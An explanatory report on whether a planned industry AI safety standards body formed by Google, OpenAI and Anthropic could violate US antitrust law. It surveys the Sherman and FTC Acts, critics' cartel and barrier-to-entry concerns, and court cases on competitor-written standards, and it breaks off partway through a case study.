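# Antitrust concerns over the AI standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

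## What are the companies planning, and what does US antitrust law forbid?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write safety standards for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, such as the newest versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Under the current plan, no government agency would oversee it. The three companies compete for the same customers, and US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, has restricted agreements among competitors since 1890. Some critics speak of a cartel. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, does not expect the companies to need an antitrust waiver, meaning legal permission for conduct the law might otherwise forbid. Who is right depends mostly on what SAFA would do, and little information about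 that is public.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for US brokers. The brokerage industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis wanted the AI body to have federal oversight too, and to get most of its money from industry.

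Developers of frontier models would submit each new model to the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception, and federal agencies and the US National Labs would take part where national security was at stake. Submitting models would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being released on the US market. The body itself would choose the benchmarks and the scores above which a model counted as frontier, whatever its country of origin. Models that scored lower, for example those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

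The most important remark for antitrust comes late in the essay, where Hassabis wrote that the framework could tighten if the situation became serious enough, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". The law treats an agreement among competitors to develop less, or later, very differently from an agreement on how to test.

In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of rival labs and European officials. Recent US government actions had strengthened his case. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half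 weeks negotiating their release without a settled procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners vetted by the government.

The proposal quickly won endorsements, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman (Fortune, 2026). But the lab chiefs disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

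By September the three companies were discussing a joint standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, published on 13 September, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the talks began before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google and said the idea went back to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which drew on an agency dispatch.

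By then the government had dropped out. The White House had drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry, but the draft stalled, and accounts of the reason differ. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which recounts The Information's reporting in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may well be true, since the two chief executives could have swayed officials. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

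The companies went ahead with their plan. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information on 24 September, described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The name SAFA first appeared in that story.

### What SAFA would do, and what is still open

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already share a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. The new body is supposed to have more force and perhaps to take a direct hand in testing. 李 gives the longest list of its functions, and now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a short item from a Hong Kong finance channel, gives most of the same ones:

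- supporting outside testers who examine a model before its developer releases it
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the safety commitments that labs have so far made voluntarily into standards, by spelling out how to carry them out
- setting the qualifications that independent auditors must have
- deciding which models count as frontier models and therefore fall under the standards
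- perhaps running safety and capability tests itself

now財經 describes the standards as voluntary. None of these accounts mentions the power to coordinate a slowdown that Hassabis had floated in July, or any say over prices or release dates.

The last function on the list was still under discussion in September because the government already does some of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Some members of the companies' working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for the job and wanted to add further tests. It was still undecided how the two bodies would divide the work and whether they would overlap.

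Meta and many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, according to 李, but SAFA's standards could reach them later if their models crossed the threshold. A company could therefore be subject to rules it had no part in writing. Nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, as Stan noted, so it is unclear how strongly those rules would constrain companies. This is probably the largest gap for an antitrust lawyer, because a published test restrains companies very little if they can ignore it without consequence, but a great deal if members refuse to deal with anyone who fails it.

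The working group had also discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. Nobody had yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the kind of body the companies want than of who will run it.

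Hassabis's essay, Amodei's call for coordination and OpenAI's confirmation are on the record. The name SAFA, the launch date, the absence of oversight, the functions and the candidates all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets repeated the story without adding independent evidence, and The Next Web, which carried Stan's article, said it had not verified the report.

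As of 6 December 2026 there was no public report of a launch, an appointed leader or a list of members. Meanwhile, on 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI arm of SpaceX) signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation centred on independent audits and internal controls. On 6 December Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the labs would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Somebody will have to decide who is qualified to do these audits, which is one of SAFA's planned tasks.

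### Agreements among competitors: Section 1

Suppose three bakers sell most of the bread in a town. They agree on a hygiene test in which an inspector swabs each kitchen once a month, and a bakery that passes may put a sticker in its window. They also agree to charge six dollars a loaf. Both are agreements among competitors, and the same sentence in the statute covers both, but a court would treat them quite differently.

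Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, it would outlaw most commerce, since even a contract to sell flour to one baker keeps that flour from another. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate economic actors made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrains trade, and that it is connected to interstate or foreign commerce. The last requirement is easy to meet for AI services because companies sell them all over the country.

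The main limit on Section 1 is that it requires an agreement. A baker who sees a rival charging six dollars and sets the same price does not violate it, however much customers suffer. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories. Each company had its own reasons to stay out, and the plaintiffs offered too little to suggest a deal. By the same reasoning, three AI labs that each decide on their own to test for biological risks have not made an agreement.

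A standards body is different because its purpose is to make decisions jointly. Putting SAFA into a separate corporation would not help the founders much. The teams of the National Football League tried a version of that defence in *American Needle* (2010). They licensed their logos through a jointly owned company and argued that a single company cannot conspire with itself. The Court unanimously rejected the argument because the teams remained separate businesses with separate interests and made their agreements through the shared company. A majority-independent board of the kind that Hassabis proposed would give SAFA a better case that a particular rule was its own decision and not its founders', but the founders would still have agreed to set SAFA up and, presumably, to follow its decisions. A lawsuit over SAFA would therefore probably depend on whether the restraint was reasonable, which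 US courts can assess in more than one way.

The per se rule is the harshest. Under it, courts condemn some kinds of agreement among competitors without examining their effects, because such agreements so rarely do any good. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging, and dividing up customers or territories. The rule also covers output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make or sell less, since scarcity raises prices. So are some group boycotts covered, in which competitors jointly deny a rival something it needs to compete. The plaintiff does not need to define a market or show that anybody paid more. Bakers who fix a price of six dollars cannot defend it by arguing that the price is fair or that they will spend the extra money on cleaner kitchens.

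In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that a combination to raise or steady prices is illegal per se, even if its members never set a price. Large oil companies in the Midwest had bought up surplus petrol from small refiners in the 1930s to keep it from pushing down prices. They pointed out that federal officials had known of such buying and gone along with it, but officials' informal approval gives no immunity from a law that Congress passed. The White House's reported advice to the three AI companies to sort out standards among themselves would not protect SAFA either.

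### The rule of reason and the quick look

Most other agreements, including most product standards, fall under the rule of reason, by which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The modern procedure comes from *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). American Express had contracts that stopped shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees, and the federal government and a group of states sued. The Supreme Court, dividing five to four, ruled for the company and described three steps, with the burden of proof passing back and forth:

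1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof means higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof means market power (the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing enough business to make it unprofitable) plus some evidence that the agreement harms competition.
2. If the plaintiff manages that, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the agreement.
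3. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement could reasonably have achieved the same benefit.

The plaintiffs in *American Express* failed at the first step. They had shown that shops paid higher fees, but the majority reasoned that a card network serves shops and cardholders at once, so the plaintiffs needed to prove harm to the two groups taken together. They had not done so, and the volume of card transactions had grown by 30 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Plaintiffs commonly fail at this step, so the most important argument for a defendant to win is usually that the rule of reason applies. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) the Court cited a count in which about nine in ten rule-of-reason decisions since 1977 ended because the plaintiff had not proved a substantial anticompetitive effect.

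*American Express* concerned a vertical agreement, one between a business and its customers, but SAFA's rules would be horizontal agreements, those between competitors. The Court remarked that it had sometimes found harm from horizontal agreements without precisely defining a market. A plaintiff with direct evidence of harm, such as a model that stayed off the market because of a SAFA rule, might therefore avoid a long dispute over what "the market for frontier models" is.

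The bakers' hygiene test should easily pass this analysis. The sticker tells customers something they want to know about a kitchen they cannot see, and each baker remains free to set prices, bake as much as he likes and advertise a kitchen cleaner than the test demands. The answer may change if the test required a model of oven that only the three founders owned. A fourth baker could then show at step one that the requirement kept competitors out, and at step three that swabs alone would be enough to check hygiene.

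"Procompetitive" has a narrow meaning in antitrust law. The bakers can defend the test by arguing that it helps customers choose or draws more people into buying bread. They cannot ask the judge to weigh public health against competition. The same limit would apply to the AI standards body. Although its founders speak of catastrophic risk, it would have to defend its rules on the grounds that they lead to better products, better-informed buyers or a larger market.

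The "quick look" falls between the per se rule and the full inquiry. A court uses it when an agreement is not one of the classic per se kinds but its likely harm is clear to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics. The court then asks the defendant to justify the agreement without first requiring lengthy proof of market power and effects. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the college sports association had capped the number of football games its members could sell to television, which restricted output on its face. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because teams in a league must agree on some things to have a product at all, but it struck the plan down without requiring an elaborate market study.

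The Supreme Court limited the use of the quick look in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association, which included about three quarters of the state's dentists, restricted how members could advertise discounts and the quality of their work. A court of appeals took a quick look and found a violation. The Supreme Court sent the case back for closer analysis, reasoning that patients have trouble judging dentistry, so limits on misleading advertisements might plausibly help competition. AI companies can similarly argue that few buyers can judge for themselves whether a model is safe, and that a seemingly restrictive rule may make safety claims more believable. But four justices disagreed in the dental case, and a rule on when to release a model looks much more like a cap on televised games than like a rule on advertising.

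### Monopoly and unfair methods: Section 2 and Section 5

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising a market, attempting to monopolise it and conspiring to do so. The first two offences don't require an agreement. A single baker can break Section 2 by buying up all the flour in the county to keep it from rival bakers. Size alone is lawful. Under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. In August 2024, a federal trial judge found that Google had broken Section 2 in internet search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default.

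Section 2 fits SAFA less well. A plaintiff would have to show that one of the founders has monopoly power in frontier models or is dangerously close to gaining it, but the three compete hard with one another. Courts have mostly refused to find a monopoly by adding separate companies' market shares together. Section 2's conspiracy offence avoids part of that difficulty, but it requires proof that the companies specifically intended to create a monopoly. A plaintiff who can prove an agreement will generally find it easier to sue under Section 1.

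Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 forbids "unfair methods of competition". The phrase covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more, though how much more has been disputed for decades. It is accepted that Section 5 covers invitations to collude, even when they are turned down. If a baker proposes that all the bakers charge six dollars a loaf and the others refuse, there is no agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against the invitation. Competitors who meet to discuss their safety plans have many chances to make such an invitation carelessly.

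### Who can bring a case

| Law | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | Justice Department, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | Court orders, treble damages, criminal penalties |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Monopolising, attempting to monopolise or conspiring to do so | Justice Department, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | The same, though prosecutions are rare |
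| FTC Act, Section 5 | Unfair methods of competition, including Sherman Act violations | FTC alone | Orders to stop the conduct |

Only the Justice Department can prosecute. The Sherman Act allows fines of up to 100 million dollars for a company, or more if the gain or loss from the offence was large, and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice the department prosecutes almost only clear per se offences such as price fixing, so it is unlikely to prosecute a company for openly adopting a safety standard.

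The FTC has no criminal powers, but its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has commented on AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development. He was referring to agreements to limit development, so his remark does not show how the FTC would view a testing standard.

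State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs can also sue if an unlawful agreement has injured their business or property. A winning plaintiff normally recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. Each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others pay their share, which pushes defendants to settle early.

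One such case was under way before the name SAFA became public. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act over an alleged pact to slow AI development, not over a standards body. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. A sympathetic administration can decline to sue over SAFA, but it cannot stop customers, excluded rivals or the states from suing. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to claim damages, long enough for a different administration to take office.

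## What do critics fear, and how do the companies answer?

People who call the planned standards body a cartel may mean any of three things. Some fear that the companies will compete less, especially by agreeing to slow down. Some expect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford or cannot meet. Others object that private firms would decide matters that belong to government. Critics often combine these complaints, but each calls for a different remedy. For instance, federal supervision would give the public some control over SAFA but would not help a small developer pay for testing.

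Most of the criticism came before The Information published SAFA's name and planned functions on 24 September. The critics were reacting to Amodei's 12 September essay calling for coordination and to early word of the talks, so some of what they attacked may never become part of SAFA. The best-known attack came a day after the essay, from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report published by the technology site Gizmodo on 15 September, collects objections from Gomez, legal experts and the head of the FTC, and includes Lehane's reply.

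### Would the companies slow down together?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps. Anthropic took the first alone, promising outside evaluators the same kind of access to its work as employees. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards "as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that companies would still train models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

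A standards body could do the first half of that second step without the other half, but Amodei presented them together. His argument for acting jointly also makes the idea risky under antitrust law. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a description of this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party believes it would gain by defecting. Bakers who would all like to charge six dollars a loaf are in the same position, since none of them dares to raise the price alone. Antitrust law deliberately stops the bakers from agreeing on a price, and it gives judges little room to treat competitors differently because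 their cause is a good one.

The four subscribers who sued in September rely on this complaint. They wrote that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", in a passage Stan quotes. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They need a court to treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' friendly replies as acceptance. That argument seems weak, because executives can applaud a proposal without promising to follow it, and each company may have its own reasons for caution. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, makes a looser form of the accusation in Information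 Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), but he also calls coordinated safety work "a very hard problem".

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that a cartel like the oil exporters' could form at all, because technology executives seem fiercely competitive and Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of such a pact. The argument has some merit. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and Meta did not, customers could move to Meta, and the three would be under pressure to speed up again. But a cartel is illegal even if it fails. The companies' better answer is that none of SAFA's reported functions involves the pace of AI development. That answer is less reassuring because Hassabis and Amodei have both raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown alongside common standards.

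### Could rivals afford the rules?

Gomez's main concern was who would write the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he asked whether a few "market-dominant" Silicon Valley companies should set global safety standards and also determine how fast the technology progresses. He accused these "oligopolies" of asking to bend competition rules and called the result "a cartel by any other name". He did not dispute that AI needs guardrails.

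He offered two precedents. The first dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote bond ratings into its capital rules. It recognised three rating firms and published no criteria for others to qualify. Over the next 25 years it admitted four more, but mergers absorbed them and left only three, which later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The second dates from 1985, when European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

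In both cases, public authorities gave private firms their privileged position. SAFA as planned would have no such backing, so a developer could ignore its verdict unless customers, insurers or a regulator began to insist on it. The precedents would apply much better if the government later required frontier models to pass SAFA's tests before release, as Hassabis proposed in July.

Cohere has a commercial interest in this warning about Silicon Valley. It sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, and a government that does not want to depend on American labs is an ideal customer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Cohere was seeking partners in other "middle power" countries and had announced a deal to buy the German company Aleph Alpha that would value the combined business at around 20 billion dollars. A company of that size could probably also pay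 for a good deal of testing. Gomez may still be right, because rivals are often the first to notice that a standard shuts them out, though they are also the most likely to resent a standard that works as intended.

Others without a competing model to sell share the worry. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts about safety cooperation. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece on Amodei's earlier proposals, compared the danger to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules meant to protect the public to its own advantage. Yildirim reported that the FTC's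 chair spoke of "barriers to entry" when he commented on the companies' requests.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how such exclusion can work in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to drive out competitors by cutting its prices has to lose money first and hope to win it back later. Raising the competitors' costs is often cheaper. Rivals with higher costs immediately sell less or charge more, even if none of them goes out of business, and the leading company can then raise its own price or take their customers. The leader's own costs may rise too, but in their model the strategy is still profitable if the market price rises by more than the leader's average cost does. Product standards are one way to raise rivals' costs, and a leader whose product already complies may pay almost nothing.

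Suppose every developer under the standard had to spend $20 million a year on testing, audits and incident reports. That expense would burden a small developer more than a large one.

| Hypothetical developer | Yearly revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Medium | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Large | $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% |

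If the small developer would otherwise have made a profit of 15 million dollars, it now loses 5 million, while the large one is barely affected. A fixed cost like this does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so developers that stay in the market have no direct reason to raise their prices. The harm occurs when developers leave or never enter. This harm is real, but it would be hard for a plaintiff to prove because nobody can point to the products that a missing competitor would have sold.

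Unlike the developer of a closed model, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, watch how people use them or cut off a dangerous customer. If a standard required these controls, open-weight developers could not comply, however much they spent. 李 reported fears that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers in particular would struggle to take part in writing its standards. The membership rules are undecided, so open-weight developers may still be included.

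The founders' record on open weights is mixed. In July, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models at the urging of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Cohere also signed, and Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, noted that Anthropic did not. The signatories warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Google and OpenAI would have trouble reconciling that warning with a standard that only closed models could meet.

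### What the EU's privacy law did to competition

There is some evidence that uniform rules can favour large firms. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, covers businesses of all sizes. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 of the world's leading websites and the outside technology vendors they used, such as advertising and analytics services, before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

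A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Most of the rise came among vendors that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, lasting only among advertising vendors, the group regulators were watching most closely.

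The study supports the fear that small firms suffer first when rules tighten, but also gives a reason not to assume that the effect lasts. It did not measure what compliance cost each vendor. A website could be liable for how its vendors handled personal data, so it had reason to stay with those it trusted. Banks and hospitals that buy AI systems might likewise prefer a model from one of SAFA's founders, even if a smaller developer had passed the same tests.

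The GDPR, however, is a law that binds everyone within its scope, and officials can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A voluntary standard is weaker, at least until important customers demand it, which suggests a smaller effect on competition. But Google could only lobby the European legislators who wrote the GDPR, whereas at SAFA it would help write the rules its rivals had to follow, so it would be more tempted to tilt them in its favour. An excluded developer could also sue the companies behind a private standard under the Sherman Act, but nobody can sue a legislature under that act for passing a law that helped the largest firms.

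### Thresholds and shared tests

The companies reply that small developers would not face the full burden. Hassabis's proposal exempted models below the frontier. In an August post on X that The Code reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He cited California's AI safety law, SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That slightly overstates the exemption, because the law places some lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, on smaller developers that have trained a very large model. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for less rigorous government tests for models below the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain, so it is too simple to treat all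 of it as a gift to incumbents or as a check on corporate power.

An exemption helps companies that never want to build a frontier model. It does less for a company trying to catch up with Google, even though that company's entry would do the most for competition. In the hypothetical above, a developer whose revenue passed $500 million would suddenly owe 4 per cent of it, 80 times the share that the large developer pays. SAFA might not use revenue as the test at all. Hassabis wanted to define frontier models by their benchmark scores, which would make a small team a frontier developer as soon as it released an unusually capable model.

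Shared tests can also save small developers money. If four large customers each required their own $8 million audit, a small developer would pay $32 million. A single $20 million test accepted by all four would save it $12 million. A certificate is also worth more to a company that few buyers have heard of than to Google, whose name already reassures them. Axios pointed out in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams, so smaller developers may have the most to gain if somebody else designs and runs the tests.

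Which effect would be larger depends on the fees, the threshold, and whether developers outside the founding group get a vote. The companies have not published these details. The charge that the founders were raising rivals' costs would be much weaker if they paid for the tests and accepted equivalent tests from elsewhere, and stronger if the required tests could run only on the founders' tools or cloud services.

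### Should private firms make these decisions at all?

Some critics would object even to a standard that every developer could easily afford. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but concluded that Amodei's moral concerns and business interests diverge. Amodei had compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

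Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Gomez said that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of AI safety (Winnipeg Free Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). This criticism grew after the White House accord of 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objected that the accord gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. 李 reported that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public worry, without necessarily solving the problem.

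The companies can answer that they asked for more government involvement than they got. Hassabis wanted federal oversight of the standards body, and Amodei called in June for binding regulation. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require independent audits of the top labs. But John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters in September that it would be hard to pass anything soon, according to Yildirim. Companies and critics largely agree that the government should have the final say, but they disagree about what companies may do together until Congress acts.

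Antitrust law can do little about this last complaint, because a private body does not break Section 1 merely by lacking a democratic mandate. The objection matters more in Congress, which would have to decide whether to trust such a body with an exemption.

### Do Amodei and Lehane disagree about a waiver?

The three companies have not taken a common position on antitrust. Amodei's essay called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation, either through a standards body like the one Hassabis had proposed or by issuing waivers. According to Stan, Amodei had in mind a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane said in Washington that he did not expect to need a waiver, and cited airlines'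 sharing of safety information as a precedent.

Amodei and Lehane were probably talking about different conduct. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing were "legally challenging". Lehane's example concerned companies exchanging information about dangers, not agreeing to release less or later. Both views could be right, since companies might need a waiver to agree on a slower pace but not to share a test. Some lawyers support Lehane on the easier question of sharing information and tests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that a standards organisation could be effective within current law.

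The two positions overlap, though. In an earlier statement that Lawfare quoted, Anthropic said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs could "collaborate on safety standards". So Anthropic had doubts about joint standards as well as about pace. OpenAI was also interested in more than standards, since Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. If OpenAI was one of the companies that made the request, Lehane's remark can apply only to the standards work; otherwise, the labs disagree on substance as well as wording.

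Google has revealed the least about its position. Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times, and had suggested in July that a standards body might one day coordinate one. Neither he nor Google appears to have said publicly whether coordinating a slowdown would require a waiver. His July proposal put the body under federal officials, but the reported plan for SAFA does not, so the proposal may no longer reflect Google's views.

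By November Amodei was emphasizing legislation more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated his second step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He also outlined a possible law that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. If Congress enacted such a limit, each company would have to obey it whatever its rivals did, and Section 1 would not prohibit them from complying. The companies would not have that protection if they agreed on the same limit themselves before Congress acted.

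## How have US courts treated standards written by competitors?

US courts usually let competitors write standards together. Excluded manufacturers have won mainly when members refused to deal with products that failed the standard, or when a company with something to gain took over the process. Most of the law comes from three Supreme Court cases, about a gas burner, a boiler part and a plastic pipe. In each, the federal government supported the excluded manufacturer.

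### Why judges tolerate joint standards

A lamp from one manufacturer fits a socket from another because the industry agreed on the size of the screw. Without that agreement, a customer who bought one company's sockets would have to keep buying that company's lamps, and a newcomer that made only lamps would struggle to sell any. Safety standards inform buyers about things they can't check, such as the wiring inside a wall. They also reward companies that spend more on safe wiring and might otherwise earn nothing extra for it.

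In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that competitors who agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make, distribute or buy certain products. It quoted the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who wrote that standardization could deprive some consumers of a product they want, end competition on quality, exclude rival producers, or make it easier for large firms to monitor one another's prices.

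The Court accepted that private safety standards can have significant advantages for competition if an association bases them on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and its procedures keep members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. Because of those potential benefits, most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to product standards. The Court added in a footnote that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on one. For example, customers can decide what to make of hygiene scores that bakers publish, but they lose that choice if the bakers jointly tell the flour mill to stop supplying any bakery with a low score.

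### Gas for approved burners only

Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members: six rival burner makers, two pipeline companies and two local gas utilities.

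According to the complaint, the burner was safer and more efficient than approved models and just as durable. The complaint alleged that the tests were not based on objective standards and that competitors of Radiant Burners influenced them. It also alleged that the two utilities refused to provide gas for any of the company's burners because the association had not approved them.

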